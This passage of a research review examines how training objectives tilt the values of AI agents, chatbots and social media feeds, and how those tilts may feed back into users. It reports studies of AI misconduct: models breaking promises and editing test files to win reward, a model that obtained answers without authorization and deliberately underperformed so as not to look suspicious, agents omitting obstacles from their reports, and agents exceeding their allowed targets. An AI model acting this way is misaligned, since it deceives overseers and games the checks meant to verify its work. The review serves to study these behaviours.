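| --- | --- |
| Persistence: continuing to work on a task despite obstacles | The agent makes more attempts before it stops, even when it has no chance to cheat |
| Reward-seeking: acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards | The agent's behavior changes when its beliefs about the grader change, while the task and the user's wishes stay the same |
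| Valuing achievement or power | The agent puts success, influence or wealth ahead of other values in many settings, including advice to users |

An agent that gives itself administrator rights to install missing software may be persistent, may expect a grader to reward the finished task, or may want more control. If it gives up the rights as soon as the software works, it is less likely to have wanted power. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that, in general, training constrains an agent's actions more than its motivations. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favor.

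Reward-seeking also overlaps with achievement, since a grader's score is a kind of social standard. But someone who values achievement usually cares about real success, so they should prefer solving a problem to fooling the person who grades it.

### Games that reward success

*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, an early test of the achievement hypothesis. The benchmark contains 134 text games, with over half a million scenes in total, in which the player chooses what a character does next. The researchers used a language model to label the scenes for harm, ethical violations and gains in power. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to collect the games' achievements behaved less ethically than an agent that chose at random. Giving language-model agents moral instructions reduced their harmful behavior.

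The games show that rewarding success can favor harmful means, but the games' writers decided which actions led to success. In a story about court intrigue, gaining power may be the only way to reach the best ending. The same training on games about running a hospice could favor caring instead. The agents were also playing characters, so their choices are weak evidence about what a model would do when helping a real user.

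*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes four games in which a language model can earn reward by exploiting a deliberate flaw, such as a poor measure of success or a chance to grade its own work. Models often learned to exploit these flaws without being told to. This supports the idea that training reinforces whatever earns reward, but the behavior could reflect a narrow habit, reward-seeking or ambition.

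### Competing for buyers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over an audience with sales pitches for electronics, campaign messages for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. Each of the three tasks had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different personalities who chose between them. The researchers trained the model to imitate the message most of the audience preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

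El and Zou used two models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, and had GPT-4o check the messages for harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against the original model exceeded 50%.

| Task | Model | Gain, in points | Harm | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | Qwen | 0.52 | Misrepresenting the product | 0.91% | 1.27% |
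| Sales | Llama | 5.93 | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.04 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.87 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.51 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.43 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Harm increased in five of the six rows, even though the researchers had instructed the models to be truthful. Most of the increases were small. For example, Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products about four more times per thousand. Llama's social media posts became more successful while containing less disinformation, so success with an audience does not always require deception.

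The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look clearer than it was. For elections, it pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen, trained with a different method. The abstract also reports relative increases from very low starting rates. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is Qwen's change from 1.66% to 4.79%.

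The simulated audience somewhat resembled real people. In a test with human participants, the Llama model trained for sales won 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%) against the original. El and Zou did not repeat this test for elections or social media.

These models learned to succeed, but their messages did not necessarily promote success as a value. Populist language became more common in campaign messages, rising from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. One trained model wrote of an assault on the constitution by the radical left, a message that appeals to societal security and tradition rather than achievement. A reward for winning can favor almost any value in a model's outputs, depending on what persuades the audience, much as the values in a feed depend on what draws replies.

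### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To test for reward-seeking, researchers need to change a model's beliefs about its grader without changing anything else. If they describe the grader in the prompt, a capable model might recognize the test and give the answer it thinks the testers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead trained models on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers about what different authorities want.

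In one set of documents, for example, an automatic grader rewards code with double quotation marks, while OpenAI's leadership wants single ones. A second set reverses these preferences. The researchers train one copy of the model on each set, then compare how often the two copies use double quotation marks. If the model follows the grader, the first copy will use them more. The documents include both preferences because a model trained only on what the grader rewards may infer that everyone else wants the same thing.

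Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models, each trained to please a different authority (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). The method generally identified the right authority, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model.

They then studied four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the checkpoints increasingly favored the grader over users, leadership and EU law. Their choices between the other authorities changed much less, so better memory for the documents is unlikely to explain the whole trend. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

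#### Breaking a promise

The coding preferences were deliberately trivial, so the researchers also tested a choice between honesty and finishing a task. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then either keep the promise or use the tool to complete its assignment. The table shows how often models broke the promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

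| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's behavior fits reward-seeking much better than a fixed preference for achievement. Before it saw any of the documents, it broke the promise about 87% of the time, which either motive could explain. But a model that valued completion for its own sake should have continued to break the promise when the grader rewarded honesty. The checkpoint mostly kept the promise, even though the documents described a leadership that wanted the task done. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern.

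Højmark and colleagues cite an incident from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview that also fits this distinction. The model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." A model that wanted only the best result would have had no reason to do this, but one that wanted to be able to keep cheating might have.

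#### Models that learned to cheat

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with automatic tests. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files. This training raised the average shift toward the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. The documents did not mention editing test files, so the models had learned something broader than how to edit them.

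The evidence that ordinary task training increases reward-seeking comes from one run of one model family, on mostly short coding tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. Olmo's training may have been too short or too different from o3's. The documents may also have failed to change the model's behavior, since Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their method extensively and warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

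### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

Suppose an agent can succeed at a task either through a habit specific to that task or by working out what the grader wants. The habit may be much more common at first, but it helps with only one kind of task, while working out what the grader wants can help with all of them.

In this example, each kind of task has its own specific habit, which starts with 1,000 times the weight of reward-seeking. Each of the 1,000 training steps uses one kind of task and multiplies the weights of reward-seeking and that task's habit by 1.01. Reward-seeking therefore grows at every step, while each habit grows only at the steps on its own kind of task.

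| Kinds of task | Steps on each kind | Reward-seeking to specific habit, after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 1 to 7 |
| 10 | 100 | 8 to 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 19 to 1 |

The total amount of training is the same in every row, so variety alone makes a very rare strategy dominant. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed toy model. In that model, more diverse training can offset reward-seeking being rarer at the start, and the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

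Trait Selection Decomposition, Apollo Research's framework for measuring training pressures, predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computation favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

Other strategies also work across environments, which weakens the argument. Reading instructions carefully, checking one's work and trying to do what the user wants are useful in almost every task. If these strategies earn as much reward as thinking about the grader and start out more common, they will benefit more from varied training. Reward-seeking has an advantage where graders make mistakes that a model can predict. Persistence should also benefit from varied training, because trying again is useful in many kinds of task. A general desire for power would benefit only if extra access or resources helped across the training tasks, and most coding exercises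 offer little of either.

### Obstacles that agents fail to report

In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra did. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

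A reward for completion could cause such omissions, because admitting that a file was missing earns no reward. Ratings could also cause them, since raters in HH-RLHF, for example, disliked answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question. The models may also have learned to write shorter reports. Even if an agent hides obstacles to look competent, the closest value in Schwartz's theory could be face, which concerns reputation, rather than achievement. And if the models had learned to succeed by any means, they should have taken more improper actions, but they took fewer.

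In an earlier comparison, OpenAI gave models hard or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the targets they were allowed to touch. It built the test after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its allowed targets in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. METR, an independent evaluator, had also found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same software.

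The fall from 48% to zero suggests that strong agents can be useful without overstepping their limits. But GPT-6 Astra also recognizes tests more often than its predecessor did. According to the AI news site Transformer, Apollo Research, which tested the model before release, concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were therefore weak evidence of alignment. A reward-seeking model that detects an evaluation has an incentive to stay within its permissions.

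### Ambition from text, prompts or training

An agent can seem ambitious without being rewarded for success, because language models are pretrained on text that includes novels about rivals, career advice and accounts of business deals. The Llama models that Christian and colleagues studied already favored words such as "success" more than Gemma models did. An agent built on Llama might therefore seem more ambitious than one built on Gemma, even if both were trained on the same tasks.

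Prompts can have the same effect. If a developer tells an agent to achieve its goal whatever it takes, a ruthless choice shows that the agent follows instructions but is weak evidence of its default values. Agents may also sound cold because they focus on useful information, not because they value success more than before. The reasoning models in Murthy and colleagues' tests tended to focus on information in this way.

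The direct way to test the achievement hypothesis is to measure a model's values just before and just after training on checkable tasks. There is little evidence of this kind. El and Zou measured harmful content, and Højmark and colleagues measured responses to beliefs about a grader, but neither study measured a profile of Schwartz values. The nearest evidence on power is that OLMo-3 pursued generally useful means more after DPO, rather than after training that rewards task completion.

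A controlled experiment could start with four copies of the same model:

- **A** receives no further training.
- **B** trains on checkable tasks and earns a reward only for success.
- **C** trains on the same tasks with rewards assigned at random.
- **D** trains like B, but also earns a partial reward for accurately reporting that it could not finish.

All four would then face dilemmas between success and caring that are unrelated to the training tasks. Half the prompts would be neutral, and half would stress the importance of succeeding.

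| Explanation | Expected result |
| --- | --- |
| Human text | All four copies choose success equally often, even with neutral prompts |
| Prompts | All four choose success more often when the prompt stresses it |
| Reward for success | B chooses success more often than A and C with neutral prompts |
| No credit for honesty | B hides more obstacles than D in new tasks |

More than one of these could be true. The experiment would also need a check for reward-seeking, because B might choose success in a dilemma only if it thought a grader wanted that answer. Researchers could train copies of B on documents like Højmark and colleagues' and see whether the copies' choices changed with the grader's preferences. If the copies kept choosing success even when they believed the grader rewarded caring, that would be much better evidence that task training had made B value achievement.

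## Whether the tilt carries over to users

A feed or chatbot that favors some values may shift its users toward them. Those users would then click, post and rate differently, and the company would train the next version of the system on what they did. This loop could strengthen the tilt even if nobody changed the objective.

### How strong the loop would have to be

Suppose a system starts with a tilt of 10 points. Users take on a fraction a of whatever tilt they see, and each point by which they shift adds b points to the next version's tilt. If the company keeps retraining, the tilt settles at

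tilt = 10 / (1 − a × b)

as long as a × b lies between −1 and 1.

| Share of the tilt users take on (a) | Response of the next version (b) | Final tilt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 8 |

If a × b reaches 1, the tilt keeps growing. In the last row, the loop weakens the tilt. That could happen on X if people reply to posts because they want to argue with them, as Epstein and colleagues suspect. A user who came to share the values in those posts would have less to argue about, so she would write fewer of the replies that had brought the posts to her feed.

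*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar threshold for one chatbot and many users. The chatbot learns from everyone's opinions and passes on a combined view. Each user treats that view as independent evidence, although it already includes her own opinion, so she counts her opinion twice. If users give the chatbot's view a weight of a, and the chatbot gives each user's view a weight of b, the group settles permanently on a false belief when the number of users times a × b exceeds 1. With 100 users, two weights slightly above 0.1 are enough. The product may not exceed 1 even with millions of users, because people tend to give each member of a large group less weight. The model also assumes a question with a correct answer, and it predicts that people will converge but not which values they will converge on.

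Users can also resist a feed's influence. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model users who know that a feed influences them and respond by consuming less of it. In the model, these users can limit or prevent unwanted shifts in their opinions and still benefit from the platform.

### When a metric becomes a person's goal

*Value Capture*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024), describes a more direct way for a proxy to change people. Someone starts with rich, subtle or unsettled values. An institution or a technology offers a simplified version, often a number, and the person lets that version dominate their decisions without adapting it. Two friends of a relative of Nguyen's skipped the opera on a European vacation because it involved too few steps, and canceled dinners because they had not met their Fitbit goals.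 A person may also join Twitter to connect with people and end up caring more about likes, retweets and followers.

In the Twitter case, the company and the user pursue nearly the same number. Predicted likes raise a post's rank, and the author sees the like count under the post. But a captured user won't necessarily adopt the values the feed favors. She could write about tradition because such posts do well, while coming to care mainly about her reputation.

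Nguyen argues that people do better with values they have adjusted to their own lives. As a rock climber, he was miserable while he tried to move up the difficulty scale, and flourished once he aimed for elegant, controlled movement. Institutional metrics are hard to adjust because they have to work the same way everywhere. No user can change how Twitter counts likes, for example. A person can follow a metric for a while without being captured if they then check whether it serves their real goals.

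Capture can also leave a person's stated values intact. An academic may still say she cares about truth but judge each of her papers by its citations. A values questionnaire would probably miss this change.

*The Value of Value Capture*, an article in the *Journal of the Philosophy of Games*, objects that value capture can be good for people and is sometimes essential. A recovering alcoholic may do better to care only about an unbroken run of sober days than to weigh each drink against the pleasures of the party. The same holds for any series of choices that each look reasonable but together leave the person worse off.

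Nguyen grants that capture sometimes does more good than harm, so the objection narrows his claim more than it refutes it. It also does little to defend like counts, because the recovering alcoholic adopts a rule to protect something she values, whereas few people join a social network in order to care about likes.

### Social media use, achievement and conformity

In *Social Media is Shifting the Values in our Societies*, Uysal, Alavi and Bezençon (2026) tested whether social media makes people place more importance on two of Schwartz's values. They theorize that people see idealized versions of other lives, feel inferior and want approval, which they can seek by achieving more or by fitting in.

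The first study used answers from about 135,000 people in 15 European countries, collected between 2002 and 2008. The researchers formed 13 pairs of culturally similar neighbors and used Google searches for "Facebook" to decide which country in each pair had adopted social media faster. They compared how values changed after Facebook opened to the general public in 2006. Achievement values rose significantly more in the faster country in nine of the 13 pairs, and conformity values did in seven. The pooled estimates were 0.12 for achievement and 0.10 for conformity, both statistically significant.

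These estimates cover everyone in a country, including people who had never used Facebook. If the share of users differed by 20 percentage points between two neighbors in 2008, the extra users' values would have had to shift five times as much as the average, which is a lot for values that usually change slowly. The financial crisis of 2008 may also have affected neighboring countries differently.

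In the second study, an experiment, Uysal and colleagues recruited 644 people in Britain who used both Facebook and LinkedIn, and analyzed data from 600 of them. Participants spent five minutes on their Facebook feed, their LinkedIn feed or the BBC's news page, then answered questions about their values. The paper's abstract reports a causal link between social media use and both values, but browsing Facebook did not raise the need for approval on average. The result depended on self-rumination, the tendency to dwell on negative thoughts about oneself. The table shows the estimated effect of Facebook on each value through the need for approval.

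| Self-rumination | Achievement | Conformity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | −0.114 | −0.112 |
| Average | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| High | +0.104 | +0.103 |

Facebook seems to have reassured some people and unsettled others, and the two effects canceled out. The estimates in the first and last rows are all close to the threshold of statistical significance. LinkedIn had no significant effect at any level. The calculation multiplies two relationships, and the researchers randomized only the first. They assigned people to a website but could not assign a need for approval, so some other trait might explain why people who want approval also value achievement and conformity.

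In their third study, Uysal and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people in Britain and analyzed the 598 whose phone screenshots confirmed how much they used social media. Heavier use was associated with a greater need for approval, which in turn was associated with valuing achievement and conformity more, but this indirect association held only among people high in self-rumination. The paper's text also reports an effect for people with average self-rumination, but the confidence intervals for that group include zero. Because this was a survey, people who already wanted approval may have spent more time on social media.

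None of the three studies compared a ranked feed with an unranked one, so they provide little evidence about ranking. Users comparing themselves with others could produce these effects even in a chronological feed, and so could visible like counts. Facebook introduced its Like button in 2009, so comparison is a likelier cause of the change between 2006 and 2008. The values in the posts are a less likely cause, at least if Facebook's feed resembled X's, which demoted self-enhancement. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly varying both the ranking and whether people can see like counts.

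### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether one conversation with a chatbot could change which values people put first. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas from Reddit. In one, the poster had to choose between taking a better-paid job in another city and staying in a city that both the poster and a partner liked. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice and answered 19 of the 57 items in the Schwartz questionnaire, with no item repeated.

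The procedure differed between groups only on the second dilemma. Before writing their advice, 150 people discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, 50 with each. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything, and the prompt named no values. The other 50 read a fixed summary of the dilemma that the same three models had helped to write.

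The main outcome was personal focus, the average rating for openness to change and self-enhancement minus the average for conservation and self-transcendence, on a six-point scale. The table shows how much more personal focus rose among people who talked to a chatbot than among those who read the summary.

| Chatbot | Extra rise in personal focus | In standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 0.43 points | 0.51 |
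| Claude | 0.38 points | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 points | 0.37 |

Self-enhancement accounted for most of the shift, rising by 0.54 to 0.59 points. People's ratings of concern for others barely fell. The researchers did not analyze individual values, so the increase could reflect achievement, influence over others or wealth.

By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the groups no longer differed significantly. About a third of the narrowing in the gap came from the summary readers, who kept drifting toward personal focus, and the rest from the chatbot users, who moved back toward where they had started.

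Rahman and colleagues suspect that the chatbots passed on the individualistic leanings of Western societies. But they did not score the values in the chatbots' replies, so they cannot link the shift in users to a tilt in the model. The shift could also have come from spending more time on the dilemma. The conversations took a few minutes longer than reading the summary, and people might weigh personal interests more heavily after thinking longer about any such dilemma.

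Influence can last longer when a chatbot tries to persuade. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which people chatted for five minutes with a chatbot instructed to change their moral judgments. The change lasted two weeks, whereas neutral chats had no effect.

Even a shift that fades within minutes could affect the training data, because people often rate an answer during the conversation or right after it. A user who briefly cares more about success might give a thumbs-up to advice to take a promotion. Nobody has tested whether this happens. Rahman and colleagues did not score which side participants' advice took, so it is unclear whether the shift changed even that advice.

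### Political attitudes on X

The seven-week randomized experiment by Gauthier and colleagues separated the effect of X's ranking algorithm from the effect of the rest of the platform. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one. The table shows the differences, in standard deviations, between people who switched feeds and people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

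| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement with X | **+0.14** | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | **+0.11** | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | **+0.08** | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | **+0.12** | +0.01 |
| All political attitudes combined | **+0.12** | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
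| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Only the figures in bold are statistically significant. A small sample is unlikely to explain why turning the algorithm off had no effect, since that group was three times as large. In an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one also left political attitudes unchanged.

No participant switched to the ranked feed and then back, so the study does not show that the algorithm changes minds permanently. The people who turned the algorithm off had chosen it, or left it on by default, before the study began. They may differ from people who seek out a chronological feed in ways that the researchers could not measure.

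Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow, and their data partly support this explanation. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. These follows also affect the chronological feed, where the people who switched would have seen 60% more posts by conservative accounts. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one kept the accounts they already followed, so much of what had influenced them remained.

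The effects on attitudes seem to come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. The experiment also did not measure basic values. Party loyalty, which may reflect those values better than opinions about a current event do, did not change.

### From changed behavior to new training data

An experiment on a short-video platform shows how users' behavior can alter later recommendations. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign to get people to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to rest. Users randomly chosen to be eligible for the boost used the platform 14.75% more late at night and 2.18% more overall during the campaign week. Their use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

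Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. The campaign produced the missing data, and the recommender then showed these users more celebrity content. On this explanation, the users' tastes never changed. A feed can therefore tilt further because the recommender has learned more about its users, so a growing tilt alone is not evidence that their values have shifted.

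For chatbots, the evidence is less direct. Qiu and colleagues analyzed users' messages in WildChat and found sudden, lasting drops in conceptual diversity after new GPT versions were released. They interpret this as the first real-world evidence of a loop between language models and users. In some cases, though, diversity rose. The changes may also have occurred because new versions attracted different people or suited different tasks, and a drop in diversity does not show which values became more common. According to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), no one has studied the complete loop, in which AI systems make people's writing more uniform and are then trained on that writing.

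The table separates the links that researchers have shown from those they have inferred.

| Link | Feeds | Chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system favors some values | Shown for X | Shown for some models and some values |
| Using it changes people | Shown for political attitudes, inferred for basic values | Shown for a few minutes, inferred for longer |
| Changed people behave differently | Partly shown, through the accounts they follow | Inferred |
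| Their behavior changes the system | Shown for engagement on a video platform | Suggested by the GPT-4o update, which added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings |

These results come from different systems and concern different outcomes, so together they do not demonstrate the loop. The evidence is weakest for the link from exposure to lasting change in basic values. If users adopt only a small part of a tilt, retraining will add little to it, however closely the system follows their behavior.

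To test the whole loop, a company would need separate models as well as separate groups of users, because when one recommender learns from everybody, a change in one group's behavior can also affect the other group's feed. The company could split its users into two populations, train a recommender for each on that population's data alone, and temporarily tilt one recommender toward tradition. If the loop exists, that recommender's users would still see more posts about tradition than the other population, and rate tradition as more important, several rounds of retraining after the company removed the tilt.

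## Replacing an unchosen tilt with chosen values

A company that discovers a tilt can leave it alone, or it can decide which values its system should favor and change the objective. Some people object to the second option because they think a system that gives people what they choose leaves the value judgments to them, and that correcting the result imposes the company's judgments instead.

### Whether following behavior is neutral

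The philosopher Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) describes the advantages of building systems around revealed preferences. Such a system can work with data it already has, respond to people in real time and avoid doing things that nobody wants. Welfare economists have also studied the approach closely. A defender of this approach could add that nobody at the company has to decide whether tradition matters more than novelty.

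Gabriel replies that behavior is a poor guide to what a system ought to do. People choose things that harm them because of addiction, ignorance or impatience. They have preferences about how other people live, and some want others to fail. People also adapt to their circumstances, so someone who has had few opportunities may come to want very little. A feed could have the same effect if users who see only hostile political posts stop looking for better ones.

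Behavior is also ambiguous. To infer a preference from a reply, a designer has to assume something about how people choose, and different assumptions lead to different feeds. The designer must also decide whose behavior to learn from.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a preference is only evidence of what someone values. Much research on recommenders ignores this distinction and assumes that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one they find most rewarding.

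Chatbot ratings raise a different problem, because the company makes a value choice before anyone rates an answer. It picks the standard, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, for raters to apply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters usually judge how well an answer meets such a standard rather than report what they want for themselves.

These arguments show that engagement ranking involves a value choice. An artificial agent has to pursue some objective, as *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes, so somebody has to pick one. But the arguments don't show that companies should override users whenever the two disagree. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not sufficient for aligning a system with people's values. Revealed preferences can still count for a lot under that view.

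A system can still be neutral in a weaker sense, by working about equally well for people with different values. Gabriel thinks designers may have to pursue this deliberately, because some training methods may suit some values better than others. Reinforcement learning resembles utilitarianism in that it maximizes a total, which makes it harder to build a system that respects rights no total may override. A feed's weighted sum has the same limitation, because enough predicted replies can outweigh almost anything else in the sum.

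This weaker neutrality is testable. X's feed did not achieve it in 2024, when the values it amplified matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'.

### Tilts that a company could foresee

Designers can often foresee that a proxy will favor some values over others without knowing which ones. They could have predicted that a large weight on replies would favor posts that provoke replies, but they would have needed data to predict whether those posts would express tradition or caring. A company could collect that data by scoring a sample of posts for the values they express and checking which values go with replies.

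Companies have seldom looked so far ahead. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues say that designers usually react to problems, fixing them one at a time and often after they have become widespread. Designers also tend to notice the problems that affect them and the people they know, so a tilt can last because the people who could correct it don't mind it. Companies had a better excuse for not knowing their feed's tilt when scoring posts for values required thousands of hours of human labor. A language model can now do most of that work, so a company that still doesn't know has usually decided not to check.

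A company that knows about a tilt and could change the objective, but keeps it, has chosen to accept the tilt, though it may not have wanted the tilt for its own sake. When Facebook dropped its test of ranking "bad for the world" posts lower, it chose usage over a better feed, but it would presumably have taken both if it could. Whether a company wanted a tilt or only accepted it matters when judging its motives, but doesn't change which posts users see.

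According to Nikita Bier, X knew about its ragebait problem before it changed the reply predictor, so it was choosing to keep the tilt for as long as it waited. OpenAI's release of the sycophantic GPT-4o update is a less clear case, because some testers had said only that the model felt slightly off. That gave the company a reason to investigate, but it did not yet know what was wrong.

### Ranking posts by values

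Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built a system that lets people choose the values in their feed. It works in four steps:

1. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on all 19 Schwartz values.
2. The user gives each value a weight between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more). Values the user leaves alone have a weight of 0.
3. The system multiplies each score by the weight for that value and adds up the results.
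4. It sorts the posts by their totals and keeps X's order for ties.

Suppose a user wants to see much more caring, somewhat more achievement and somewhat less dominance. In one post, a nurse thanks the colleagues who covered her shifts. In another, a company founder boasts about driving a rival out of business.

| Value | User's weight | Nurse's post | Founder's post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caring | 1 | 5 | 0 |
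| Achievement | 0.5 | 1 | 6 |
| Dominance | −0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **5.5** | **1** |

The nurse's post ranks higher. If the user raised the weight on achievement to 1 and reset dominance to 0, both posts would score 6 and keep their relative order from X's original ranking.

The weights also set exchange rates between values. In the table, two points of achievement make up for one point of caring. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single score is reasonable for narrow choices such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. It fits less well when people don't see their values as exchangeable. A weighted sum cannot express a condition either, such as wanting to see more caring only in political posts.

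#### Can people recognize the result?

In the first experiment, the single-value test described earlier, people recognized the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials. About 37% of the 141 participants were right in all four trials, which would happen about 6% of the time by guessing. People recognized feeds ranked by achievement 87% of the time and feeds ranked by hedonism 69% of the time, but only 30 and 39 people, respectively, saw these feeds, and the margins of error overlap.

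In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. The researchers randomly assigned each person a limit on how many values they could change, either between one and five or all 19. Each person then tried to tell their own feed from X's.

| Values the person changed | Trials in which they recognized their feed |
| --- | --- |
| One | 72.6% |
| More than one | 61.5% |
| Everyone combined | 63.4% |

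Recognition was significantly lower when people adjusted several values than when they adjusted one (p = 0.02), but this comparison was exploratory. The downward trend with each additional value was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

Lowering a value may also be harder to notice than raising one. If a user only lowers dominance, all posts without dominance score zero and stay in X's order, so the new feed may look almost the same as the old one.

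#### How much the feeds changed

For the 47 people who could adjust all 19 values, the average rank correlation between the new order and X's was 0.06, or almost none, across 188 feeds. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values people want to see. But shuffling the posts at random would also give a correlation near zero. The low correlation shows that the controls changed the order a great deal, but it doesn't show whether X's order went against users' wishes.

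Better evidence comes from what people chose to change. To measure how strongly a feed expressed a value, the researchers added up the scores of its posts, giving more weight to posts near the top. The highest possible total was about 42.

| Group of values | Average increase after re-ranking |
| --- | --- |
| Self-transcendence | 4.47 |
| Openness to change | 3.83 |
| Conservation | 1.31 |
| Self-enhancement | 1.27 |

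All four groups increased because the new ranking replaced posts that expressed few values. Self-transcendence, which Epstein and colleagues found X had demoted, increased the most. The smaller increase for conservation, which X had amplified most, also suggests that people wanted a different balance.

Before re-ranking, hedonism (8.86) and stimulation (7.13) were the strongest values in these people's feeds. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as evidence that engagement ranking favors individualistic values, but they did not compare these feeds with chronological ones. People may post about pleasure and novelty more often than about other values, which could explain the scores even if ranking had no effect.

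The weights people chose correlated with their answers to the values questionnaire at 0.39 on average, so what they wanted to see only partly matched what they valued. A company that set the weights from a questionnaire would often get them wrong. The experiments also lasted only one session, and they tested whether people recognized the new feeds, not whether they would keep choosing them over X's.

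### Changes to working recommenders

Companies began adjusting recommenders for particular values years before language models could score posts. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues found that designers usually identify a concept, such as clickbait, and train a model on human labels to detect it. They can then add the concept to the training objective, favor product changes that improve the measure of it, or move items up or down when the feed is shown.

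| Organization | Goal | What it measured or changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | Well-being | Included "meaningful social interactions" in several recommenders in 2017 and 2018 |
| Twitter | Healthy conversation | Built a prototype that measured shared attention, shared reality, variety and receptivity |
| Spotify | Fairness to artists | Defined a fair playlist as one with artists at different levels of popularity |
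| Telefónica | Well-being in a health app | Matched activities to personality, such as social activities for extroverts |

The Telefónica researchers reported a meaningful improvement in well-being. Facebook's change affected far more people, but the company had published no data on their well-being when Stray, Vendrov and colleagues wrote in 2021.

Each organization had to replace a broad value with something it could count, which can leave out much of that value. For example, a playlist could satisfy Spotify's definition of fairness and still include no artists from most of the world.

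In most of these cases the company decided what to measure. A volunteer food delivery service instead asked its drivers, donors, recipients and staff to help design the system that matched donations with recipients. Researchers modeled each participant's preferences and used the models to cast votes on how to balance efficiency against equity. They reported that the new system distributed food better and that people considered it fairer. This would be much harder on a social network that affects billions of people, many of whom are not users.

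### Written principles for language models

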